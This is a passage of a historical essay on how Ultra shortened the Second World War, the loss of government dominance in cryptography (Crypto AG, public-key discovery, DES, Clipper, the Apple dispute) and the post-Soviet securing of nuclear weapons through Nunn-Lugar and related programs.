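Axelrod also warned that leaders may be overconfident about predicting an opponent just when the stakes are highest, because the opponent then has the most reason to try something new. In December 1944 Germany prepared its Ardennes offensive under radio silence and sent the orders by courier. The attack surprised the Allies, although Hinsley thinks they might have avoided the setback if they had considered Ultra more carefully.

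### How much Ultra shortened the war

Hinsley believes the Allies would have won the war without Ultra, but much later. Britain survived until June 1941 with little help from it, and he thinks Germany would have lost anyway once it was fighting the Soviet Union and the United States. But without Ultra, he believes, Rommel would have taken Egypt in 1942, and the U-boats would have delayed the buildup of troops and supplies in Britain. The invasion of Normandy in June 1944 also depended on knowing where the German divisions were. The Allies identified and located 58 of them with only two mistakes that mattered. Hinsley thinks it reasonable to believe that without Ultra the invasion would have had to wait until 1946.

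Patrick Beesly, who helped run the Admiralty's tracking room, said only that without Ultra victory at sea would have come later and with much heavier losses. Rohwer put Ultra first among the causes of the U-boats' defeat in May 1943, and thought that without it the defeat would have come months later, "perhaps many months". Knowles went furthest, saying that Britain could have been beaten to its knees. Oehlen estimates that from December 1942 on, Ultra saved 421 merchant ships, or 40 percent of those the Allies would otherwise have lost.

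The estimates for shipping are firmer than those for the whole war, because a later invasion might not have delayed victory by as much. The Soviet army might have defeated Germany without the invasion, and Rohwer suggested that the first atomic bomb might have fallen on Berlin. Hinsley accepts that nobody can settle such questions. An invasion delay of many months seems well supported, but a two-year delay would have required several separate Allied setbacks.

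### Secrecy after the war

Britain and the United States kept Ultra secret for almost three decades after the war. Publishing the story would have brought the codebreakers credit but no new military advantage. The secret was of little further use against West Germany, which did not go back to using Enigma, but other governments still relied on rotor machines and would have looked for something safer if they had known that Enigma had been broken. The later sale of weakened cipher machines to foreign governments also depended on buyers not suspecting that the machines were weak.

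Historians therefore spent a generation describing battles without knowing one of the reasons they turned out as they did. Deutsch's *The Influence of ULTRA on World War II* credits Gustave Bertrand, a French intelligence officer, and F. W. Winterbotham, a British one, with the revelations that opened the subject in the 1970s. When Karl Dönitz, who had commanded the U-boats, heard them, he said he had feared "time and again" during the war that the Allies were reading German ciphers, but his experts had always found another explanation. He said the Allies' silence after the war had finally reassured him.

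## How governments lost their lead in cryptography, 1970s to 1990s

Britain and the United States came out of the Second World War with a large lead in making and breaking ciphers, and they kept it for about thirty years. Britain's Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) and the US National Security Agency (NSA) employed most of the people who understood the subject. The once-secret NSA history *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1998) explains that only governments could afford to work on it seriously. In the 1970s university researchers and companies began to catch up in public, and the NSA spent the next twenty years trying to slow them down.

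The agencies were still strong when this happened. In 1976 a committee chaired by William Perry, a future secretary of defense, told the NSA that it was close to a codebreaking success comparable to those of the Second World War. Three years later another panel found that the NSA's codebreaking against the Third World was at an all-time peak. But the panel also noticed that public researchers were already producing technology that only specialists used to have.

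### Crypto AG

The agencies also influenced what other governments could buy. The CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, including Iran, India, Pakistan and the Vatican. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) reported their ownership, drawing on the two agencies' internal histories.

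The arrangement began in 1951, when the company's founder, Boris Hagelin, agreed over dinner in Washington to sell his best models only to countries that the United States approved, and older, weaker ones to everyone else. In the mid-1960s the NSA worried that electronic circuits would make unbreakable ciphers possible. One of its analysts, Peter Jenks, saw that a circuit could produce a stream of characters that looked endless and random but repeated often enough for the NSA's computers to find the pattern. Hagelin needed help with electronics, and in 1967 his company brought out a machine whose inner workings the NSA had designed. In 1970 the CIA and the BND bought the company for about $5.75 million, according to the Daily Herald's reprint of Miller's report, *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*.

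Crypto made at least two versions of each product, a secure one for friendly governments and a rigged one for the rest. The NSA still had to intercept the messages, but it could sometimes decode in seconds what might otherwise have taken months to break. At times, including in the 1980s, roughly 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from Crypto's machines. The Soviet Union and China suspected the company's Western ties and never bought from it.

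The 40 percent figure comes from people describing their own success, but the operation is well established. The Swiss Federal Council (2021) also described the joint ownership and reported that Swiss intelligence had learned from 1993 onward that the company was exporting weak devices.

### Encryption without a shared key

Ciphers of the time required the sender and receiver to share a secret key, which someone had to deliver. Singh's *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography* describes banks that sent vetted riders across the country with keys in padlocked briefcases. The American government shipped keys by the ton. The cost of delivery grew with every new user, and a courier could sell the keys.

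*Public-key cryptography* makes the delivery unnecessary. Singh compares it to handing out open padlocks. Anyone can snap one shut on a box, but only the person who made the padlocks has the key that opens them. The most famous mathematical padlock is RSA, named after Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT. It works like this with very small numbers:

1. The receiver picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get 33.
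2. The receiver subtracts 1 from each prime and multiplies the results: 2 × 10 = 20.
3. The receiver finds two numbers whose product leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. The numbers 3 and 7 will do, since 3 × 7 = 21.
4. The receiver publishes 33 and 3, and keeps 7 secret.
5. Someone who wants to send the message 4 works out 4³ = 64, divides by 33, and sends the remainder, 31.
6. The receiver works out 31⁷ = 27,512,614,111 and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, the original message.

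An eavesdropper can see 33, 3 and 31, but needs the 7. To find it, they have to split 33 into its two primes. This is easy for 33, but RSA called for primes of a hundred digits or more, and nobody knew a practical way to split the product of two primes that large.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford found a different method, which lets two people create a shared key over a line that others can hear. Suppose the two people openly agree on the numbers 3 and 17, then the first secretly chooses 6 and the second secretly chooses 7. The first sends the remainder of 3⁶ divided by 17, which is 15, and the second sends the remainder of 3⁷ divided by 17, which is 11. Each then raises the number they received to the power of their own secret number and again takes the remainder after dividing by 17. Both 11⁶ and 15⁷ give 8, which they can use as the key to an ordinary cipher.

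### Two discoveries

GCHQ had both methods first. In the 1960s its cryptographer James Ellis was considering the cost of managing keys for the armed forces. Like everyone else, he assumed that secret messages required a secret key. Then he read a wartime Bell Telephone report about protecting phone calls by having the receiver add noise to the line and later subtract it, so that an eavesdropper hears only noise. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls realizing that a receiver who took part in the encryption would not need a key from the sender. One night he proved in a few minutes that this was possible in principle, but the proof relied on impossibly large tables of numbers. He was weak in number theory and left the practical method to others.

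Clifford Cocks, who had recently left a doctorate in number theory, heard about the problem within weeks of joining GCHQ and solved it the same evening. His method is a special case of RSA. His colleague Malcolm Williamson then found the method that Diffie and Hellman later published.

| Idea | At GCHQ | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret key is possible | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 |
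| RSA | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 |
| Creating a shared key over an open line | Williamson, by August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 |

GCHQ's lead was therefore more than six years for the general idea, but less than three and a half for RSA. Ellis misjudged how soon it would end. In July 1976 he wrote that Diffie and Hellman had little idea how to make their proposal work, and about a month later they had a method. Bomgardner recounts in *Non-Secret Encryption* that NSA official Andrew Arenth concluded in an October 1976 memorandum that the secret was out.

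### Why GCHQ did not use its head start

GCHQ seriously considered using Cocks's method but decided that it cost too much. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, Cocks says it would have needed special hardware and still have been very slow. Ellis had started looking for an alternative to shared keys to save money, so there was no point in adopting one that cost more. Cocks thinks GCHQ made the right decision at the time.

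Bruce Schneier, a security writer, gives a less flattering explanation in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*. He writes that the British did not see their invention as a way to solve the problem of managing keys. This contradicts Ellis and Cocks, who say they started from that problem. But Schneier also points out that Diffie and Hellman thought of digital signatures, which let a receiver check who sent a message, and the British did not. Diffie told Wayner (1997), in *NY Times on history of public key crypto*, that Ellis had conceded to him, "You did much more with this than we did."

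Wayner also suggests that Britain might have changed the history of the internet by publishing the method. Britain did not allow patents on mathematics then, so anyone could have used it for free. But GCHQ had little reason to propose publication in 1973. Hardly anyone outside governments used ciphers, and Cocks says he did not foresee how his idea would be used as technology developed. GCHQ shared the method with allied agencies and otherwise kept it secret. It is hard to call this a waste, since GCHQ could not yet afford to use the method itself.

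GCHQ stayed silent long after secrecy had stopped being useful. By the mid-1980s public-key cryptography was widely known, and in 1987 GCHQ was about to announce its part in the discovery. Then Peter Wright, a retired intelligence officer, published his embarrassing memoirs, *Spycatcher*, and GCHQ became cautious again. It didn't make the announcement until December 1997, a month after Ellis died.

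### The 56-bit key

The NSA had a chance to influence public encryption before Diffie and Hellman published their work. In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards asked companies for a cipher to protect government computer data. IBM had one called Lucifer, and had set up a group under Walter Tuchman to adapt it for banking after Lloyds Bank in London asked about protecting cash machines. The NSA gave Tuchman a security clearance and worked on the cipher with him.

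NSA officials disagreed about whether to help. Johnson reports the argument that protecting one's own communications matters more in the long run than reading an enemy's. After deciding to take part, officials discussed how to limit the damage to their own codebreaking. A single popular cipher might drive out its competitors and leave the NSA with fewer to worry about. They also compromised on a key of 56 bits, or binary digits, which allows about 72 quadrillion different keys.

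The cipher became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in July 1977. Academic critics had already objected that someone with about $9 million could break it. They also suspected that the NSA had built in a secret way to read messages. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence studied the allegations and described its study in *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard*. According to Johnson, the committee gave the agency a "clean bill of health".

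The critics were right that the DES key was too short. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, announced that it had built a machine to search for DES keys in less than a year and for less than $250,000. The machine tried more than 88 billion keys a second and found the right one in 56 hours. The message it decrypted was "It's time for those 128-, 192-, and 256-bit keys". The following January the same machine and nearly 100,000 personal computers found another key in 22 hours and 15 minutes, according to EFF's *Cracking DES*.

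Each added bit doubles the number of keys, so a slightly longer key would have taken much longer to find. The table shows how long the 1998 machine would have needed to try every key of a given length.

| Key length | Time to try every key |
|---|---|
| 56 bits | 9.5 days |
| 64 bits | 6.6 years |
| 80 bits | About 435,000 years |
| 128 bits | About 120 billion billion years |

DES's 56-bit key could help the NSA only while the agency could afford far more computing power than anyone else, and computers were getting cheaper every year. For about two decades at most, the NSA could search all the keys and a small private group could not. The NSA proposed a more sophisticated cipher in 1987, but banks had spent so much on DES that they asked to keep it.

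### Pressure on researchers

Johnson writes that the NSA "hunted diligently for a way to stop cryptography from going public". The National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds university science, had supported both Hellman's work and Rivest's. Two NSA officials visited the foundation in April 1977, but it refused to give the NSA any control over future grants.

In July an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, an engineers' society that was about to hold a symposium on cryptography. He used plain paper instead of NSA letterhead. Arms export rules covered cipher equipment, and Meyer argued that many of the symposium's papers would therefore need government approval before publication. Scholars hurried to get legal advice. A journalist discovered that Meyer worked for the NSA, and the Senate decided to hold hearings.

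Admiral Bobby Inman became the NSA's director in the same month. His senior staff offered him three options: do nothing, ask Congress for a law, or seek voluntary cooperation. The group that broke Third World ciphers wanted to do nothing, because any public discussion might lead those countries to buy better machines. Inman tried for a law, and his lawyers drafted a bill that would have let a board hold back sensitive cryptographic information for up to five years, with prison for anyone who disobeyed. Congress and the White House wanted fewer Pentagon controls on trade, and nobody seems to have considered the bill seriously.

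Inman had more success in person. At Berkeley, he and the faculty talked for an hour without understanding each other, until the vice chancellor asked his colleagues to suppose that Inman was telling the truth about the danger. These talks led to a board that would review papers before publication if their authors chose to submit them. Hellman, once a leading critic of the NSA, voted for the review system and later applied to the agency for research money.

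The board asked for very few changes, so it can't have slowed the research much. It also gave the NSA a working relationship with researchers the agency could not control.

### Export limits and the Clipper chip

The arms export rules gave the government more power over companies than over professors, because a company needed a license to sell cipher products abroad. But American rules could not stop foreign companies from making their own. DES was widely used outside the United States even though the government restricted its export. Johnson cites a March 1994 study that counted 1,952 cipher products developed and distributed in 33 countries. By then the export limits were costing American companies sales that foreign companies could make.

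In April 1993 the Clinton administration tried a different approach, letting people have strong encryption while the government kept copies of the keys. The NSA had developed a telephone device for this called the Clipper chip, and the government made the system an official standard in February 1994, according to MIT OpenCourseWare (2005).

Each chip had its own key, and the government would store a copy. At the start of a call, the chip also sent the key for that call, encrypted so that the government could unlock it. An official with legal authorization could then listen in, however strong the cipher was. Blaze calls this arrangement *key escrow* in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*. It was meant to give callers more privacy from everyone except investigators.

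New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* describes how a coalition from across the political spectrum opposed the Clipper chip. Stewart Baker, who defended the chip in *Wired* magazine, mocked its opponents as people "who couldn't go to Woodstock because they had too much trig homework". One of those opponents, the computer scientist Matt Blaze, then found a serious security flaw in the chip. According to EFF, the proposal was dead by 1996.

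*A Milestone in Encryption Control* lists four reasons scholars have given for why key escrow failed. Public knowledge of cryptography had grown, people were challenging the encryption rules in court as unconstitutional, the administration was at odds with Congress, and companies feared losing foreign customers. Scholars have done little to establish how much each contributed. Pednekar-Magal and Shields argued in 2003 that the White House knew Congress would have killed the Clipper chip if the administration had not given up on it first.

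The flaw Blaze found embarrassed the government. Engineers might have been able to fix it, but not the lack of demand for Clipper. Crypto AG's customers bought rigged machines because they did not know they were rigged, while anyone who bought a Clipper phone would know that the American government held a key. By 1994 those buyers could choose other products, many of them foreign.

Between 1996 and 2000 the government relaxed its export limits in stages, until American companies could sell most strong encryption products abroad.

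### What the agencies lost

In 1979 Robert Kibler, an NSA mathematician, predicted that the agency's technical advantage would "certainly be eroded" as other people discovered and spread what it knew. The knowledge did spread, but the agency kept collecting intelligence for much longer. Crypto AG still supplied a large share of what the NSA decoded in the 1980s, years after Diffie and Hellman had published. The BND left the operation in the early 1990s, fearing exposure, and the CIA continued alone until 2018. By then online encryption had made the company much less important.

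The agencies also looked for other ways to get around encryption. EFF says that from 2000 on the NSA tried to insert hidden weaknesses into encryption standards. Bomgardner, who writes for the NSA's history center, concludes that the agency carried on its mission successfully. Someone in his position would be unlikely to conclude otherwise, but the record of Crypto AG supports his conclusion for at least the first two decades.

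The agencies lost more after 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents about their surveillance. The Blavatnik School of Government's *End-to-End Encryption* (2021) describes how technology companies then encrypted the data they stored and expanded their use of *end-to-end encryption*, which only the sender and receiver can undo. Governments began to warn that they were "going dark".

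Businesses and the public gained a great deal from the same change. Public-key cryptography protects billions of online purchases and bank transactions. In *Front doors and strong locks*, Robert Hannigan (2016), then the director of GCHQ, said that encryption had gone from a tool of advantage between superpowers to a foundation of individual freedom and safety. He also admitted that his agency had not been "instinctively keen to share" its work with outside academics.

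Officials who tried to slow the spread of encryption could still argue that delay was valuable in itself. Inman's bill would have held information back for at most five years. In a 1979 speech, the first in public by an NSA director, he pointed out that the agency would not be in the business if it never broke ciphers. It could keep reading a foreign government's messages for as long as that government used a weak machine.

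This argument works well for Crypto AG. The rigged machines helped the United States monitor Iran during the hostage crisis of 1979 and pass intelligence to Britain during the Falklands War. The argument is weaker for the campaigns against publication and for Clipper. Neither seems to have delayed public encryption by much, and Meyer's letter drew attention to research that the NSA wanted to keep quiet. Delay also left businesses and private citizens with weaker protection for longer, which the agencies do not mention in their accounts of their success.

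### The dispute over Apple

Governments can no longer keep strong encryption to themselves, and they now ask companies for access to particular services. Britain's dispute with Apple is about Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the encryption keys for iCloud accounts on users' devices, so Apple cannot read those accounts even when it receives a lawful request.

The British government secretly ordered Apple, through a technical capability notice, to keep the ability to read accounts. In February 2025 Apple withdrew the feature for British customers. Privacy groups filed a legal complaint the next month, and senior American officials also objected. Britain later narrowed its demand to users in the United Kingdom, and Apple went back to court (Constantin, *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*, August 2026).

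On November 19, 2026, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears national security cases, confirmed that the order exists. The government had refused to confirm this for almost two years. According to *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026), the tribunal found that adversaries would learn nothing from the confirmation that they could not learn elsewhere. It has not yet decided whether the order is lawful.

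The British government argues that a judge can authorize a search of a criminal's home, car or parcels, and that online data should be no different. It says the notice only requires Apple to go on helping as it has for years. Liberty, one of the groups suing the government, replies on its campaign page *Tell your MP* that criminals and hostile states will look for any way in that exists. Clipper's opponents had much the same worry, although the US government would have stored the keys itself, while the British government wants Apple to keep them.

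Apple could read most iCloud accounts before it introduced the feature, so the order restores an old risk. But a large store of keys is a tempting target, and determined criminals can encrypt their files before uploading them. GCHQ's technical officials argued in 2018 that criminals would not simply switch services once they knew the authorities had access. The tribunal plans to hear the main case in the first half of 2027.

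## The United States after the Soviet collapse and the securing of Soviet weapons

Within a few months in 1991, as the Soviet Union fell apart, the United States gained a much larger lead than the codebreaking agencies had held. No other country came close to it in military power, and its old enemy was nearly bankrupt and wanted help. For some years American officials could ask Moscow for things that no earlier Soviet leader would have considered, such as letting American contractors help cut up Soviet missiles.

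### The unipolar moment

The columnist Charles Krauthammer named this advantage in *The Unipolar Moment* (1990), before the Soviet Union had dissolved. He rejected the common forecast that Japan, Germany or a united Europe would soon share power with the United States. After Iraq invaded Kuwait that August, the United States quickly sent forces to the Gulf, while Germany and Japan mostly stayed in the background. Krauthammer concluded that the United States was the only country able to play a decisive part in any conflict it chose to enter.

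He expected powers equal to the United States to appear in "another generation or so", and elsewhere suggested three or four decades. If Americans ruined their economy, the moment might last only a decade. He was less sure that Americans would want the role. He thought they would need it mainly against small, hostile states with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, such as Iraq and perhaps later North Korea.

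In *The Unipolar Moment Revisited* (2002), Krauthammer recalled that most people had taken his thesis for wild optimism or American arrogance. By then some forecasts were longer than his. In 1999 the scholar Coral Bell argued in The National Interest's *American Ascendancy* that unipolarity would last at least another four decades or so, until about 2040.

People disagree about whether the unipolar moment has ended, and if so, when. President Biden declared the post-Cold War era over in his 2022 national security strategy, and in January 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio called a unipolar world an anomaly. If they are right, the unipolar moment lasted about three decades, close to Krauthammer's guess.

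American leverage over Russia lasted only about half as long. In the 1990s the Russian government depended on foreign loans. Then oil prices rose, and in 2006 Russia finished paying off its debts to Western governments early. After that, offers of American money had much less effect.

### Loose weapons and a doubtful Congress

The Soviet Union left behind 30,000 nuclear weapons, an estimated 40,000 tons of chemical weapons and a large biological weapons program, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon office that later ran the American response. Four of the fifteen new countries had nuclear weapons on their territory. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had the third, fourth and eighth largest nuclear arsenals in the world, although Moscow kept the launch codes.

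After four decades of worrying about Soviet strength, Americans now worried that the collapsing state might lose control of its weapons and expertise. Unpaid guards might sell a warhead, or a foreign government might hire weapons scientists who could not feed their families. Storage sites kept their inventories on paper, so a theft might have gone unnoticed.

In the autumn of 1991, Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Les Aspin, both Democrats, proposed moving up to $1 billion from the defense budget to help the Soviet Union. The bill failed. Open Philanthropy's *Nunn-Lugar Report* attributes this largely to a lack of White House support and a perception that the money was humanitarian aid.

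A few weeks later Nunn tried again with Richard Lugar, a Republican senator. Their bill allowed the Defense Department to spend up to $400 million, but only to move, store, guard and destroy weapons and prevent their spread. Experts, including the physicist Ash Carter, briefed senators on what could happen to nuclear weapons in a collapsing state. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (2012) says the briefings won over senators who disliked the politics, and the Senate approved the bill by 86 votes to 8. President George H. W. Bush signed it two weeks later, and the Soviet Union dissolved two weeks after that.

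Comparing the two bills cannot show how much the experts' briefings mattered, because the second bill was also smaller, had a Republican sponsor and left out general aid. Open Philanthropy reports that some accounts do make this comparison, and credit the experts with the different result because the danger and the Congress were the same.

Congress approved another $400 million in each of the next three years, a little more than 0.1 percent of the annual American defense budget.

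### What the money bought

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) gives the results for the former Soviet Union as of May 2013. (CTR stands for Cooperative Threat Reduction, the program's official name.)

| | Number in 1994 | Eliminated by May 2013 | Target for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads (deactivated) | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 |
| ICBMs | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 |
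| ICBM silos | 831 | 498 | 652 |
| Mobile ICBM launchers | 442 | 197 | 359 |
| Bombers | 233 | 155 | 155 |
| Nuclear air-to-surface missiles | 906 | 906 | 906 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 936 | 695 | 748 |
| Missile submarines | 48 | 33 | 40 |

The agency says that destroying the missiles deactivated "up to" 7,616 associated warheads. These warheads lost their missiles, but Americans did not necessarily watch anyone dismantle them.

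The program also paid for better security at 24 storage sites, for more than 600 shipments of warheads to safer storage or to destruction, and for an electronic inventory to replace the paper one. It found civilian work for more than 22,000 weapons scientists.

Critics objected that paying Russia to scrap old missiles could free its own money for new ones, since it had already promised large cuts in its 1991 arms treaty with the United States. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the act a wasteful and dangerous illusion. The objection has some merit for Russia, which might have destroyed many of these missiles later without the aid. It is weaker for the other three countries, which had little money and good reasons to bargain over the weapons. It hardly applies to guarding warheads, which the Russian government was plainly struggling to pay for.

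In May 1992 Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus promised to give up the nuclear weapons they had inherited. Ukraine, which had about 1,900 long-range warheads, hesitated longest. In January 1994 it agreed with Russia and the United States to send them to Russia. In return it would get fuel for its power stations, American money for dismantling the missiles, and security assurances. The last warheads left Kazakhstan in 1995 and Ukraine and Belarus in 1996.

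### The airlift from Kazakhstan

Removing the warheads still left bomb material in places that Moscow had lost track of. In 1993 Vitaly Mette, who ran a metallurgical plant in northeastern Kazakhstan, offered to sell Andy Weber, an American diplomat, about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. According to RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire*, the Soviet navy had wanted it for submarine fuel, but that fuel project ended in 1981 and Moscow had apparently forgotten about the uranium.

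Weber and an engineer from the American laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, saw the material in March 1994. The National Security Archive says it was more than 90 percent enriched, which made it attractive to any government that wanted a bomb. The United States bought it, and trucks left the plant with it at three o'clock on a freezing November morning, according to Kassenova's *Project Sapphire* (2022). According to The Astana Times' *Project Sapphire*, three large military transport planes took it to Oak Ridge, and American technicians later diluted it for civilian use under international safeguards.

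Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant* reports the Kazakh account that President Nursultan Nazarbayev started the project with Russia's full knowledge, and gives the uranium's exact weight as 581 kilograms. The Hiroshima bomb used about 64 kilograms, so this was enough for nine bombs of that type, not the twenty-five that Frontline's *Project Sapphire* claims. Twenty-five would have been possible with a more economical design.

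### Warheads into reactor fuel

In February 1993 Russia agreed to turn 500 metric tons of uranium from its warheads into fuel for American power stations over twenty years. The program became known as Megatons to Megawatts.

Weapons uranium is about 90 percent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, while most power reactors need only 3 to 5 percent. One kilogram of weapons uranium mixed with 23 kilograms of natural uranium, which is 0.7 percent uranium-235, makes 24 kilograms at about 4.4 percent. According to Good Energy Collective's *Megatons to Megawatts*, the Russians diluted the uranium and sold it to USEC, an American enrichment company. USEC gave them as much natural uranium as they had used for the dilution.

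The last shipment reached Baltimore in December 2013. The White House (2013) said that the fuel had come from 20,000 warheads and had supplied nearly a tenth of American electricity over fifteen years. The number of warheads appears to have been calculated from the total weight of uranium, since it works out at exactly 25 kilograms per warhead. The total weight is more reliable, as is the program's share of the market, which the U.S. Energy Information Administration puts at about a third of American reactors' enrichment needs.

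In 2005, the Carnegie Endowment called the program commercially sustainable. American utilities needed fuel anyway, so taxpayers did not have to cover the cost. The money also kept people working in Russia's nuclear industry when, according to The Moscow Times (2013), many feared what impoverished scientists might do.

The arrangement accustomed American utilities to buying Russian fuel. USEC kept importing it under a 2011 contract, though it now came from ordinary commercial enrichment, according to World Nuclear News' *Megatons to Megawatts program concludes*. Congress banned such imports in 2024, two years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but allowed exceptions until 2028.

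### Why Russia and its neighbors agreed

In 1946 Stalin refused to let foreign inspectors into his atomic plants. His successors in the 1990s let American contractors work at missile bases and shipyards, largely because they wanted the same result as the Americans. Russian generals had nothing to gain if a warhead was stolen, and rusting submarines cost money even in port. Nazarbayev seems to have wanted the forgotten uranium removed as much as Weber did.

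Russia also kept its deterrent, which the Baruch Plan would not have allowed the Soviet Union. Nunn-Lugar helped Russia scrap weapons it could not afford but left it with thousands of others. The Americans paid as the work went on, so neither side had to make a large concession first and trust the other to follow.

The results were also hard to reverse, which eased the commitment problem. In 1993 nobody knew who would govern Russia ten years later, and a promise from President Boris Yeltsin might not have bound his successor. But his successor could not reuse a silo that workers had blown up, or recover uranium that American reactors had already used as fuel. Vladimir Putin, who succeeded Yeltsin, did order new missiles, but building them took time and money.

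### Where cooperation stopped

In 1992 Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had secretly kept a biological weapons program that a 1972 treaty banned, and his government agreed with the United States and Britain to exchange visits. Foreign experts saw civilian laboratories but never got into the main military ones. Outsiders still cannot tell whether Russian officers had something to hide or only resented being inspected. Kazakhstan, by contrast, let Americans help dismantle an anthrax factory at Stepnogorsk.

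In October 2012 Russia announced that it would not renew the agreement under which the Nunn-Lugar program operated there. The agreement expired the next June, when the program was still about 1,650 warheads short of its 2018 target. A narrower agreement kept some nuclear security work going, but Russia ended most of that after its relations with the United States deteriorated over Ukraine in 2014. By then the most urgent work was largely finished.

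The assurances to Ukraine fared worst. On December 5, 1994, in Budapest, Russia, the United States and Britain signed a memorandum promising to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders and not to use force against it. If someone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, the three countries would ask the UN Security Council to help. Otherwise they promised only to consult. American negotiators chose the word "assurances" because "guarantees" would have suggested a duty to fight, like the one the United States has to its NATO allies.

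Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. As a permanent member of the Security Council, it could veto any action against itself, the problem Baruch had raised in 1946. The United States and Britain sent Ukraine weapons and money, though the memorandum did not oblige them to.

John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep its nuclear weapons to deter Russia. The invasion makes this look prescient, but Ukraine did not control the launch codes, and many of the missiles had the wrong range for hitting Moscow. Building a working deterrent would have taken years and a lot of money, without Western aid and with Russia watching. Ukraine could probably have gotten a better deal, such as firm promises of weapons if Russia attacked. It had the most leverage before the warheads left. The promises it received in exchange were easy to break, and rebuilding the missiles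 afterward would have been much harder.

### The end of New START

The treaties that limited the remaining weapons have also lapsed. New START, which the two countries signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and let each inspect the other. They extended it for five years in 2021, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Both sides still roughly kept to the limits, though the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an American finding that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024.

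In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year, without inspections. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that President Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. Six days later Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. American officials wanted a new treaty that would also cover China's growing arsenal and Russia's shorter-range weapons, but China refused to take part.

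In *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, Schneider (2026) defends Trump's decision not to extend the treaty. He argues that Russia had stopped implementing it, so an extension would have bound only the United States, which might soon face two nuclear equals. Putin's offer weakens the claim that only the United States would have been bound, although the United States could not have checked Russia's compliance through on-site inspections. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START, warned senators that if the United States began adding warheads to its missiles, Russia might be able to add them faster.

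On November 19, 2026, Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They gave no timetable, and Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they announced no arms control talks. Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). This may slightly improve the chances of such talks. But the three countries, with Britain and France, have held a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results, as Daryl Kimball points out in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

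### Aid, NATO and the wider opportunity

Few people now dispute that securing the weapons was worthwhile, but people disagree about whether the United States wasted the larger chance to make Russia a lasting partner.

The economist Jeffrey Sachs, who advised the Russian government in the early 1990s, thinks Western aid was too small and came too late. In 1992 the leading industrial countries announced a $24 billion aid package, but most of it was loans and credits, and much of the money did not arrive that year. No aid program after the Cold War matched the scale of the Marshall Plan. Russian output fell by about 40 percent over the decade, and many Russians came to associate democracy with poverty.

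Russia in 1992 largely lacked the working courts, experienced companies and effective tax collection that western Europe had in 1948. In July 1998 the International Monetary Fund led a new rescue package of more than $22 billion, but Russia defaulted the next month. More money in early 1992, when reformers were strongest, might have done more good, but it probably would not have determined what kind of government Russia had in 2022.

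The dispute over NATO enlargement is more bitter. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined the alliance in 1999, and seven more countries, including the three Baltic states, joined in 2004. George Kennan, the diplomat who devised the policy of containing the Soviet Union, warned in 1997 that enlargement would inflame Russian nationalism and harm Russian democracy. Nunn also opposed it, but Lugar was one of its earliest supporters. William Perry, Clinton's defense secretary, wanted to wait several years, partly to protect the work with Russia on nuclear weapons.

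Russian leaders objected to NATO enlargement from the start. In Budapest, on the day the Budapest memorandum was signed, Yeltsin warned that enlargement could bring a "cold peace". Russians also complained that the United States had broken its word, because Secretary of State James Baker had told Mikhail Gorbachev in February 1990 that NATO would not move east. Baker was discussing Germany, and no treaty contains such a promise, but he did say it. The Russian parliament also delayed approving the START II arms treaty until 2000, partly because of NATO enlargement.

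Supporters of enlargement reply that Russian politics was already turning toward nationalism and the use of force before NATO invited anyone to join. An extreme nationalist party won the most votes in Russia's parliamentary election in December 1993, and Yeltsin invaded Chechnya a year later. Supporters add that the Central Europeans asked to join, and could do so safely only while Russia was too weak to stop them. Russia has since invaded Georgia and Ukraine, which were outside the alliance, but no NATO member.

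This last comparison is good evidence that NATO membership protected the countries that got it, but it cannot show that Russia would have attacked them otherwise. The weapons program provides some evidence of how badly enlargement damaged relations. The United States kept paying to scrap Russian submarines after NATO enlarged in 1999 and 2004, and Russia kept shipping uranium to the United States until 2013, so enlargement did not end practical cooperation, as Perry had feared it would.

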